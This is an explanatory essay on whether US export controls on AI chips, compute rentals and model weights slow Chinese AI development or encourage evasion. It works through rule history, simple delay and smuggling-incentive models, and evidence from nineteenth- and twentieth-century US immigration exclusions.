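# Whether nationality and access restrictions on AI chips and models slow development or provoke evasion

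## What is restricted, and what slowing or evasion would mean

An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technology can go to a foreign country or person. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most capable AI chips out of China. It has since extended them, in some cases only for a time, to dozens of other countries, to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate, to rented computing power and to AI models themselves. The Netherlands and Japan restrict the machines that make advanced chips, and some AI companies refuse customers from particular countries. People disagree about whether these restrictions slow Chinese AI or mainly lead Chinese companies to do without American suppliers. Much of the dispute is about how much slowing and evasion occur, because a restriction can slow its target even if it is widely evaded.

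### Chips, compute and weights

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or one of Huawei's Ascend series, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Data centres value these chips because they carry out thousands of complex calculations at the same time, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Compute is the computing power available for training or running models. Because chips differ in power, analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same power.

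American firms accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI compute capacity in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia alone for 67 percent, according to Stanford figures in the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The forum, a US policy institute, says China has plenty of data, manufacturing capacity and trained people, which leaves compute as one of the few inputs that are both scarce and open to control. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, but US foreign direct product rules can require a licence for goods made abroad with American technology or equipment.

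Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. They are stored as a computer file, which can be copied without removing the original. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A chip, by contrast, can only be in one place, so if 10,000 chips go to Malaysia, an inspector can in principle go there and count them.

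In practice, nobody counts smuggled chips very well. The American Action Forum says that enforcers lack the means to track chips at scale. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* says that smugglers route servers through third countries and intermediary companies, so they do not need to carry them by hand. This answers a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and does not fit in a backpack.

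The difference between chips and weights shaped the one US rule that tried to control both, in January 2025. It covered the weights of closed models, which developers keep private, if training took at least 10^26 calculations. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone may download, and any closed model weaker than the best open one (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). Requiring a licence for open weights would not restrain anyone, because the files are already on the internet.

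A customer can also use a model through its developer's service without holding the weights, or rent a chip that stays in someone else's building. A control on shipments doesn't cover either kind of use unless the government extends it.

### Four tests of who is excluded

The first US chip rule restricted chips by destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a licence to send advanced chips to China or transfer them within it. By autumn 2026 the destination test covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

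A Chinese company can easily get around a destination test by taking delivery through a subsidiary in a country that isn't on the list. In 2023 the bureau therefore added a headquarters test. A company now needs a licence wherever it operates if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau.

Citizenship is a third test, and an older one. Under US export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, wherever they live. Releasing controlled technology to such a person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export". An American laboratory can therefore need a licence to show a design to one of its own foreign employees. The 2022 licence requirement for chips did not apply to deemed exports. The same rule did create new deemed-export requirements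 for certain other technology and software, but foreign nationals could go on receiving whatever they had already lawfully received. In June 2026 the US government applied the citizenship test to AI much more forcefully, barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

The fourth test is the user's location. An AI company applies this test when it refuses connections from a given country. This blocks an American on a business trip there, while that country's citizens can still use the service abroad.

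These tests can give different results for the same person. A Chinese citizen might live in Toronto, work for the Canadian subsidiary of a Beijing company and rent chips in Malaysia. A headquarters test would exclude her employer. If she moved to a Canadian firm, that test would no longer affect her, but a citizenship test still would, and a ban on all foreign persons would also exclude her Canadian-born colleagues. A location test aimed at China would not cover her in either job, and the result of a destination test would depend only on how the rule treats Malaysia.

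The US also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that nobody may send controlled goods to without a licence. In October 2022 the bureau tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on it. Some had been listed since 2015 for supercomputing that officials linked to nuclear weapons work.

Whether a licence requirement works as a ban depends on how officials treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve. Under a "presumption of approval", they approve unless there is a strong reason to refuse. Otherwise, they decide case by case. Changing the presumption can open or close a market even if the list of controlled chips stays the same.

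### The US chip rules from 2022 to 2026

Restrictions on Nvidia's high-end chips began in August 2022 with orders to individual companies, and a general rule followed on 7 October. The part on chipmaking equipment took effect that day and the part on AI chips on 21 October, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Most applications to send the chips to China faced a presumption of denial.

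Chip designers responded with products engineered to fall just below the performance limits. A year later the bureau changed the limits to cover those products, added the headquarters test and extended the destination test to more countries, several of them in the Middle East. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the official text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), on 25 October 2023, and most of it took effect on 17 November.

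On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It exempted 18 close allies. Most other countries received an allocation of chips, with a presumption of approval for licences up to that amount and a policy of denial beyond it. The same package included the controls on closed model weights. The rule formally took effect at once, but companies had until 15 May to comply.

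They never had to, because the Trump administration announced that week that it was dropping the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported. But the bureau had only told its officers not to enforce the rule until it could revoke it, and the older controls on China and on Chinese-headquartered companies stayed in force, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The rule remained on the books, unenforced, for eighteen months.

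In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip though no longer its best, to Chinese buyers under licences that the Commerce Department grants case by case. On 19 November 2026 a new rule took effect that formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights that the government had never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule's main additions are licence requirements for chips bound for data centres that rent computing power on a large scale to Chinese-headquartered companies, and for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US policy therefore both tightened and loosened between 2022 and 2026. Washington closed some routes, opened one for the H200, and announced a worldwide system that it abandoned before anyone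 had to comply with it.

### What officials said they wanted

With the 2022 rule, the bureau wanted to limit China's access to advanced computing for weapons design (including nuclear weapons), military decision-making, and surveillance. But it restricted the chips for almost everyone in China, arguing that the country's policy of fusing civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell which items serve which use.

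Later statements set broader aims. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarizes the December 2024 rules as aimed at "delaying" China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. A month later, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", an aim about market share. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the November 2026 rule a narrower purpose, to stop companies evading the existing limits by renting.

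These aims conflict. The US should sell China fewer chips if it wants China to train weaker models next year, but more if it wants Chinese developers to stay dependent on American hardware. A fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales would count as a success for the first aim and a failure for the second, so saying that the controls "work" means little without specifying the aim.

### Delay, cost and leakage

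Three outcomes need to be measured separately. The first is delay, or how much later a Chinese laboratory reaches a given ability than it would have without the restrictions. The second is the burden on the country that imposes them, through lost sales, paperwork and customers who switch to other suppliers. The third is how much of the restricted input still gets through, either by evasion, which breaks the rules, as smuggling does, or by workarounds, which gain the same benefit legally.

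The bureau received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule. One warned that companies unsure of the rules would "over-comply" and give up legitimate trade, and another that tens of millions of items would need checking. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's view that foreign producers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. The bureau denied that its rules were so hard to follow but simplified them, and it said it shared the concern about controls that disadvantage only American firms. These comments are predictions by interested parties and don't measure the rule's effects. Huang also had a commercial interest when he later complained that a $50 billion Chinese market is "effectively closed to U.S. industry."

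Evasion can be hard to distinguish from a lawful workaround. In the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them elsewhere, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. They had some reason to think so, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance. In November 2026, however, BIS declared that its 2023 rule had always covered some of these arrangements, particularly those where a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). On that reading, some apparent workarounds had been violations all along. Their legal status does not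 affect the size of the delay, since a rented chip computes just as fast whether or not the rental is lawful.

All three outcomes can occur together, as in this invented case. A Chinese laboratory plans a training run that would occupy 1,000 H100s for ten months, but a new rule stops it from buying any. It smuggles in 300, rents 200 abroad, and buys Chinese-made chips equivalent to 150 H100s, which is domestic substitution. If the work divides evenly among the chips, the run takes a little over 15 months, about five months longer than planned. Nvidia still sold the smuggled and rented chips to someone, so it loses half of the sale, and those chips give the laboratory half of the computing power that the rule was meant to deny it. Without the smuggled chips, the run would have taken more than 28 months, so evasion cut the delay from more than 18 months to about five.

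The American Action Forum similarly concludes that the actual controls can slow China's progress but should not be expected to stop it. One of its reasons for doubt is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly capable models despite limited compute. That example is evidence on whether the controls stopped Chinese AI, but it cannot settle whether they slowed it, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted.

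### Comparing with what did not happen

Every claim about the effect of a restriction depends on an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the restriction and is never observed. A common method for estimating it is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places or fields exposed to the restriction with the change in similar ones that were not.

Suppose that two invented countries train large AI models, and that a chip ban hits only country A.

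| | Models in the year before | Models in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (banned) | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Country B (not banned) | 30 | 45 | +15 |

The ban may have slowed A even though A grew from 20 models to 26, because B grew by 15 over the same period, from 30 to 45. If A would also have grown by 15 without the ban, it would have reached 35, so the estimated effect of the ban is (26 − 20) − (45 − 30) = −9 models.

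The result depends on that "if", which is called the parallel-trends assumption and can be stated in more than one way. B grew by 50 percent. If A would have grown by the same percentage, rather than by the same number of models, it would have reached only 30, and the ban reduced that total by four instead of nine. We can't tell from the table which estimate is right. Researchers check whether the two countries followed similar trends in earlier years, which helps but doesn't prove that they would have done so in the year of the ban.

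Two further problems apply directly to chips. Buyers may stockpile before a rule takes effect, making the first year afterwards look better than it should. The bureau gave this as a reason for acting fast in 2022, saying that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts. The ban may also change the country used for comparison. As the US tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers. If Malaysia were country B, the ban would have caused some of B's growth, and the method would exaggerate the harm to A.

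With only two countries, moreover, the estimate also includes the effect of any recession or new subsidy in either one, and the figures provide no way to separate that from the effect of the ban. The method is more reliable when a rule affected hundreds of towns or dozens of scientific fields to different degrees, because an unrelated shock is then less likely to follow the same pattern.

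## How the loss of an input turns into delay

Difference-in-differences can estimate the effect of a ban, but it doesn't explain why the effect was large or small. To explain that, we follow a laboratory that loses part of its compute. We ask how much its research suffers, how much of the compute it recovers by other routes, and how many months it falls behind. We also ask why anyone would smuggle chips to the laboratory or build new ones for it. The numbers in the examples are illustrative, except where a named study estimated them.

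### Research with less compute

An AI laboratory gets its results mainly from computers and researchers. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, says how easily one can stand in for the other. Economists often combine two such inputs in the constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, C is compute, L is the researchers' labour and a is the weight of compute. At σ = 1 the exponent ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but its limit as σ approaches 1 is Y = C^a · L^(1 − a), the Cobb-Douglas function.

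Suppose that compute and labour both start at 1 with equal weights, and that a ban then takes away compute while the researchers stay. Output falls by these amounts:

| Elasticity (σ) | Half the compute lost | 60% lost | 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 33% | 57% |
| 1 | 29% | 37% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 43% | 82% |
| near 0 | 50% | 60% | 90% |

When the elasticity is near zero, the inputs only work in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. Losing half of the buses halves the service, even if all the drivers remain. If the elasticity is between 0.5 and 2, its exact value hardly matters when the laboratory loses half of its compute, but it matters a good deal when it loses 90 percent.

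The elasticity also determines whether hiring can make up for the lost compute. With 40 percent of its compute left and σ = 2, the laboratory can regain its old output with 87 percent more researchers. At σ = 1 it needs 150 percent more. At σ = 0.5 output can't rise above 80 percent of its old level, however many researchers the laboratory hires.

Nobody knows the true value of σ with any confidence. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as one would expect if one can easily replace the other. Using raw compute, they estimated σ = 2.58. But the largest models also grew, and learning about a very large model may require experiments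 nearly as large. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they got σ = −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

So the same 27 observations, one per company per year, imply either that researchers can replace compute easily or that they can barely replace it, and Whitfill and Wu leave open which is right. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This evidence doesn't establish that a ban must cripple research or that clever researchers will get around it.

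Theorists usually just assume a value for the elasticity. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses the Cobb-Douglas function, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity below 1. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Halving the compute slows progress by 29 percent, as in the table's second row.

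In the version with near-frontier experiments, the number of experiments is research compute divided by training compute. If a ban halves a laboratory's research and training compute, that number stays the same, and the laboratory can do as much research as before on its own, smaller models. The damage then depends on whether its findings still hold for models as large as those its foreign rivals train.

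### What is left after the responses

The laboratory rarely loses everything that the ban was meant to take. Suppose it would have had 100 units of compute without the ban:

| | Units of compute |
|---|---|
| Without the ban | 100 |
| Removed by the ban | −90 |
| Smuggled in | +10 |
| Rented abroad | +10 |
| Extra domestic output | +10 |
| Left | 40 |

The laboratory has recovered a third of what the ban removed, and it is still 60 units short.

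The word "extra" in the table matters because it excludes supply that the laboratory would have obtained without the ban. If the 10 units that the ban never touched were domestic chips, which the laboratory would have bought anyway, and domestic makers now deliver 20 units, the ban caused only 10 of those 20. *Back & Forth 5*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, asks whether the controls make China decouple from the United States "even faster", which is the right question because some decoupling would have happened without them. Likewise, if a company had always planned to rent in Malaysia, its rental isn't a response to the ban.

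Domestic chips may also deliver less compute in use than they do on paper. If poor software limits a chip to 60 percent of its specified performance, 10 extra units of compute on paper replace only 6 of the units lost.

A complete ban on new chips is mild at first, because the laboratory keeps the chips it already has, but it quickly becomes severe. If the laboratory's stock would have grown fivefold every year, the old chips amount to 20 percent of the planned total after one year and 4 percent after two. A stockpile delays this only briefly unless it is enormous, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise describes state-of-the-art chips as hard to stockpile. The paper also lists developing algorithms that need less compute, a response not included in the table. Better algorithms don't add units, but they change how long the laboratory takes to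 catch up.

### From shortfall to delay

Suppose that the laboratory's compute would have grown by a factor g every year, and that the ban leaves it at every date with a share f of what it would have had. The laboratory reaches any given amount of compute late, once growth has made up for the missing share. The delay d must satisfy g^d = 1/f, and taking logarithms gives

delay in years = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

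With 40 of 100 units left, f is 0.4 and compute must grow 2.5-fold to close the gap. This takes about 7 months if compute grows fivefold a year (g = 5) and 12 months if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

Without the 30 units that came back, f would be 0.1 and the delay would be 17 months at the faster growth rate or 30 months at the slower one. The responses restored a third of the missing compute but removed more than half of the delay. The first units to return shorten the delay most, because 10 more units double the compute of a laboratory that has 10 but add only a ninth if it already has 90.

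The elasticity is missing from this formula because, if the number of researchers stays fixed, any given research output requires the same amount of compute whatever the elasticity is. The laboratory therefore reaches that output once it has that much compute. The elasticity affects the delay only if the laboratory changes its staffing, for instance by hiring to make up for the lost chips.

The formula makes three assumptions, each of which can be wrong: f is constant, ability depends only on compute, and the laboratory uses its compute as it would have without the ban.

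If the ban slows the growth of compute, f shrinks every year, so the delay is longer for later milestones. If compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 5, a milestone that was one year away arrives nine months late, and one that was three years away arrives 27 months late. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines a related case. It measures progress by "time horizon", a metric from the AI testing organisation METR for the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. In its projections, if compute takes twice as long to double, so does the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, the paper projects that a model that completes month-long tasks half of the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For a model that completes them 80 percent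 of the time, the projected delay is seven years.

That forecast concerns a shortage of money rather than a ban, and Whitfill and colleagues call it mainly illustrative. They checked one part of their forecasting model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms at different sizes. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the test decisive.

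Better algorithms shorten the delay, at least at first. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies the value of training compute by about 3.5 every year. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, effective compute grows 17.5-fold. If the laboratory with f = 0.4 can still learn new methods from papers and other companies' open models, its delay is only about 4 months. If it has to discover them through its own experiments, which have also lost compute, its algorithms gradually fall behind too. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equations, the delay then climbs from 4 months back to 7. The effect of a chip ban therefore depends partly on whether the laboratory can still learn methods developed abroad.

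How a laboratory allocates its compute can also reduce the delay. Suppose that one country has ten times as much compute as another. The formula gives a lag of 17 months at g = 5, already less than one might expect from a tenfold gap. Now suppose that the richer country puts 5 percent of its compute into its largest training run and the poorer one puts in 25 percent. The two runs then differ only by a factor of two, which corresponds to a lag of about five months. The poorer country pays for this elsewhere, because it has less compute left for experiments and for serving customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiments, training and the running of models as separate possible bottlenecks, so a country may keep up in one of these uses and fall far behind in another. A large gap in chips and a short lag between the best models are therefore compatible, and neither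 figure can be worked out from the other alone. (How large the gap and the lag have been in China's case is a matter for measurement.)

Even a short lag could be harmful. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a future in which AI systems speed up AI research, and it measures progress on a scale that ends with systems that surpass human scientists in every field. In its calibration, the leader takes about 15 months to get halfway along that scale and 3 more to reach the end. A laboratory seven months behind on the same path would still be in the first half when the leader finished.

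### Smuggling and building

Smuggling pays when

price premium > extra cost + (chance of capture × loss if captured)

The premium is the difference between a chip's price where the ban applies and its price elsewhere. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 abroad and sells for $45,000 in the restricted market, a premium of $15,000. Transport, false papers and middlemen cost $5,000 per chip. The authorities catch one shipment in ten, and each time the smuggler loses $60,000 per chip, counting the lost sale and the fine, so the expected penalty is $6,000 per chip. The smuggler therefore earns $4,000 per chip on average. If the authorities caught one shipment in six, he would earn nothing on average.

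Stricter enforcement reduces the number of smuggled chips, but the scarcity raises their price, which increases the reward for the remaining smugglers until others find the risk worthwhile again. A lawful workaround lowers the price, because a company that can rent the same compute abroad won't pay much more for a smuggled chip. By this reasoning, the US licence requirements of November 2026 for large-scale rentals should make smuggling more profitable, unless enforcement improves at the same time.

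A domestic chipmaker faces a different decision, because it must spend a large sum before it sells anything. It invests when

chance that the ban lasts × profit from the protected market > fixed cost

Suppose a factory costs $6 billion. It will earn $10 billion over its running costs if the ban lasts, and nothing if the ban ends and customers return to Nvidia. The chipmaker should build if it thinks the ban has more than a 60 percent chance of lasting. The home government can make the ban's duration matter much less by promising to buy the chips whatever Washington does.

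*Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries* (Rodrik, 1989) shows that when businesses fear a reform will be reversed, that fear acts like a tax on investment. In the paper's model, the extra annual return that investors demand to cover this risk is the yearly chance of reversal multiplied by the costs of getting in and out. If those costs come to three-quarters of the capital, a 10 percent chance of reversal requires an extra 7.5 percentage points of return, on top of what investors need to recover the entry cost. Chip factories are expensive to build and hard to use for anything else, so repeatedly imposing and lifting bans should discourage their construction in the same way.

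Once the factory is built, however, its owner cannot recover the $6 billion even if the ban ends, so the owner keeps operating as long as sales cover the running costs. Rodrik similarly found that capital stays after a reform collapses if the reversal is small compared with the cost of leaving. Lifting a ban may therefore deter new factories without closing existing ones. Some customers may also keep buying domestic chips because they expect the ban to return.

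Economic models differ on whether uncertainty delays or hastens investment. In *Wait and See* (Stokey, 2016), firms hold back irreversible projects when they expect to learn about future taxes soon, then invest in a burst once they do. That would describe a chipmaker waiting for Washington's next licensing decision. *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (Hassett and Metcalf, 1994) found instead that uncertainty can speed up investment when tax rates stay the same for years and then jump, because firms that wait may miss good conditions. Buyers of foreign chips similarly have a strong reason to order during a pause in a ban. Aizenman and Marion modelled policy that moves between high and low taxes, and found that investment depends on both the gap between the two and how long each lasts. A ban that is imposed or lifted every few months should therefore affect investment in long-lived factories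 differently from one that changes every few years.

Compared with a steady ban, an on-and-off ban thus tends to produce hurried buying while it is off and hesitant domestic investment throughout, though it can still cause more domestic investment than no ban. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that US policy has followed this pattern, with Chinese companies lawfully stockpiling equipment and renting advanced chips during the lax periods. Equipment is better to stockpile than chips because a machine keeps producing new chips for years.

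### Whether scarcity induces invention

A ban might also lead to inventions that nobody would have made otherwise. The idea goes back to the economist John Hicks, who wrote in 1932 that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", especially invention that saves on whatever has become expensive. Historians have used this idea to explain why American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones in the nineteenth century, when American workers were scarce.

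Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, showed that labour scarcity can either encourage or discourage innovation. Scarcity makes workers more expensive, so saving labour becomes more attractive, but it also leaves fewer workers to use a new technology, which shrinks the inventor's market. Scarcity encourages inventions that lower the value of an additional worker, as a machine does when it takes over a worker's tasks, and discourages inventions that raise it. With a Cobb-Douglas production function whose exponents are fixed, improvements always raise that value, so scarcity discourages them, contrary to what Hicks argued.

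Acemoglu notes that the mathematics doesn't depend on the input being labour, so we can put foreign AI chips in its place. A ban should encourage the development of a domestic chip that does the same job, because such a chip makes an extra Nvidia chip less valuable. It should discourage work in the banned country on software that gets more out of very large Nvidia clusters, because that software makes an extra Nvidia chip more valuable.

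An algorithm that gets the same result from less compute could raise or lower the value of an extra chip. In the constant-elasticity formula, it lowers that value only if σ is below 1 and spending on compute, divided by spending on researchers, is less than (1 − σ)/σ. At σ = 0.5, this means the laboratory must spend less on compute than on researchers. At σ = 1 or more, the condition never holds, so a ban should discourage research into such algorithms. Estimates of σ vary so widely that we can't tell from theory alone whether chip controls lead to more efficient algorithms.

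A chip shortage can push a laboratory into different methods, but if it had already chosen those that produced the most for their cost, the new ones aren't an advance, and it would drop them if the chips came back. In Acemoglu's model, a shortage induces real advances only where something had kept invention below its best level, for example because inventors didn't capture all the benefits of their work. Even then, the invention need not make up for the loss. In one of his numerical examples, a wage floor cuts employment by almost half, while the technology index rises only from 0.75 to 0.80. He warns that total output may fall.

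In *Immigration and Invention*, Doran and Yoon use Henry Ford's assembly line as an example of an invention that saves labour but still needs a lot of it. The line reduced the hours of work in each car, but it divided the job into 7,882 tasks and required 14,000 employees. Such a line isn't worth inventing where workers are few. Doran and Yoon tested the two theories using the US immigration quotas of the 1920s and found that inventors applied for fewer patents in the cities that lost the most immigrants, as expected in Acemoglu's complementary case. The opposite may have happened in farming. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) found no detectable effect on the farm labour market when the United States excluded Mexican bracero workers, which is hard to explain unless farms changed their technology or crops.

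Market size also matters for the country that imposes the ban. In *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, Ma, Wang and Zhu built a trade model in which US export controls slow technological progress in both the US and China, because China receives less foreign knowledge and American companies do less research. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that in the short run, if factories are already producing all the advanced chips they can, an American company can sell the same number without China, and losing Chinese customers only lowers the price. But they argue that companies plan research and new factories around the market they expect years ahead.

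## Workers excluded by nationality, from 1882 to 1964

In 1882 the United States barred Chinese labourers from entering. In the 1920s it cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe by about nine-tenths, and at the end of 1964 it stopped admitting Mexican seasonal farm workers. Each of these rules restricted employers' access to workers by nationality, and enough time has passed for economists to measure what followed.

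The 1882 and 1964 exclusions put American employers in roughly the position of a Chinese AI laboratory under the chip controls, because a government had cut off something they relied on. But that government was their own, so their losses also hurt the country that imposed the rule. The aim was different too, since supporters of the exclusions promised better jobs and pay for the workers who remained, and we can check whether those workers got them.

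### The Chinese Exclusion Act

About 100,000 Chinese people lived in the United States in 1880, nearly all of them in eight western states, according to NBER's *The Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 and American Labor Markets*. Many had come for the California gold rush or to build the railways and since moved into laundries, hotels, mines and workshops. In 1882, the Chinese Exclusion Act suspended the immigration of Chinese labourers for ten years. Congress kept renewing it and repealed it only in 1943. Supporters said Chinese workers took jobs from white workers, while many business owners feared they couldn't replace their Chinese workers.

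Long, Medici and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Chinese Exclusion Act on the Economic Development*, tested these predictions with census data from 1850 to 1940. They used the difference-in-differences method on counties in the eight states. A county counted as exposed if Chinese people made up more than 4 percent of its population in 1880, which was the median share. In the exposed counties Chinese men were on average 21 percent of all male workers, against 3 percent in the others. In simplified form, the equation was

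ln(outcome) = β × (exposed county, after 1882) + county effects + state-by-year effects + controls

The county effects account for anything permanent about a place, such as its distance from San Francisco, and the state-by-year effects account for booms and slumps that hit a whole state. The controls allow for mines and for how long a county had had a railway, because Chinese workers had first settled where those jobs were. β then measures how far the exposed counties fell behind after the Act. For Chinese workers β was −1.03, which means their number was 64 percent lower than it would otherwise have been (e^(−1.03) ≈ 0.36).

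| Outcome in exposed counties | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Chinese male workers | −64% |
| White male workers | −28% |
| Skilled white workers | −32% |
| Manufacturing output | −62% |
| Number of manufacturing establishments | −54% to −69% |

These figures describe slower growth in a region where the average county's white population rose from about 4,100 in 1880 to 39,100 in 1940. An effect of −28 percent means that if a less exposed county grew from 1,000 white workers to 10,000, a similar but more exposed county reached about 7,200. The gap for white workers opened only after the Act and was still there in 1940.

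The decline in white workers was mostly due to men not moving to the West. Long and colleagues found that exclusion had almost no effect on the number of white men born in the western states, but greatly reduced the number born in the eastern states or abroad. White miners born in the West did gain, moving in as the Chinese left. They already lived nearby, whereas a worker from Chicago had to travel more than 2,000 miles to San Francisco and knew little about the place. The losses were also larger in counties whose climate differed more from that of the East, which fits the idea that newcomers found such places harder to judge or to work in.

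The loss of Chinese workers could hurt white workers because many in the two groups did different jobs in the same businesses. Chinese workers often came as a team under a contractor who dealt with the employer in English and supplied their food and housing, so a mine or railway that lost them had to replace a whole organisation. Among counties exposed to exclusion, those where more of the Chinese workers had been skilled also lost more skilled white workers, though Long and colleagues treat this as only suggestive.

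### How far to trust the size of the effect

Long and colleagues tested whether counties with many Chinese residents would have slowed down after 1882 anyway. They found the characteristics that best predicted the Chinese share of a western county's population, then used them to pick out similar counties in the rest of the country, where hardly any Chinese people lived. If counties like these had tended to slow down for other reasons, the ones outside the West should have slowed too, but they grew faster than their neighbours.

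This makes it less likely that the harm in the West wasn't real, but a perfect placebo test would have found no difference. The eastern result suggests that places of this kind were on a different path from their neighbours, probably because they attracted European immigrants. If the same was true in the West, the real damage was larger than the estimate. Mining could bias the estimate the other way. The study controls for whether a county had ever had a mine, which treats a county whose ore ran out in the 1890s the same as one whose ore lasted.

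Workers and factories might also have moved from exposed counties to less exposed ones, which would inflate the estimated harm, as Malaysia's growth could in a study of the chip controls. Long and colleagues looked for such moves but found no gains in neighbouring counties or nearby cities. Feigenbaum (2024), in discussion slides that share the paper's title, *The Impact of the Chinese Exclusion Act on the Economic Development*, still thought some reallocation likely, perhaps to places farther away. Even if the West as a whole lost as much as the study implies, the country lost less, because workers who stayed in states such as Ohio instead of moving west kept working there.

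Feigenbaum also suspected that many of the worker counts were zero, since most western counties had few people. Zero has no logarithm, so Long and colleagues added one to every number before taking logarithms. A county that goes from no Chinese miners to one then shows the same change as a county that goes from 100 to 201. The problem could be worse for manufacturing output, because the result can depend on the unit. If a county goes from no output to $1 million, the logarithm rises by 13.8 when output is measured in dollars, but by only 6.9 when it is measured in thousands of dollars. For the number of establishments, Long and colleagues also used a method that doesn't require adding one, and it gave the larger of the two losses in the table. The direction of the effect on manufacturing therefore looks more reliable than the exact figure of 62 percent.

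They don't expect effects of this size elsewhere. The West was remote and had barely begun to industrialise, with about four workers in the average manufacturing establishment in 1880. Their estimate also includes everything that followed the Act, such as later laws and informal discrimination against the Chinese.

### Wages rose, then the replacements arrived

Hoi (2023), in *The Hinge of the Golden Door*, linked the census records of more than two million US-born men between 1880 and 1900. He compared men who had lived in labour markets with a substantial Chinese presence to similar men elsewhere, and found that the Act probably raised low-skilled wages at first. Mining labourers earned more in the affected areas, and young men who started work there just after the Act had better-paid occupations in 1900 than those elsewhere.

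The gain lasted three or four years. In the longer run, the exposed men ended up in occupations that paid 6 to 15 percent less. Hoi argues that good wages for unskilled work drew men into it and gave them less reason to learn a trade, and that other immigrants then arrived and erased the wage gains. He infers wages mainly from men's occupations, because the census didn't ask about income until 1940, and he could link only about a third of the men he looked for.

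Both studies found that most white workers gained nothing lasting, but their results for the wider economy differ. Hoi found no significant fall in the working-age population or in industrial output in exposed areas. The difference may partly be due to timing, since Hoi's data stop in 1900, whereas Long and colleagues found that the gap in white labour widened over the decades and that manufacturing fell behind later than the workforce did. Hoi's comparison is also stricter in some respects, because he matched exposed areas with others that had a similar mix of industries and share of immigrants.

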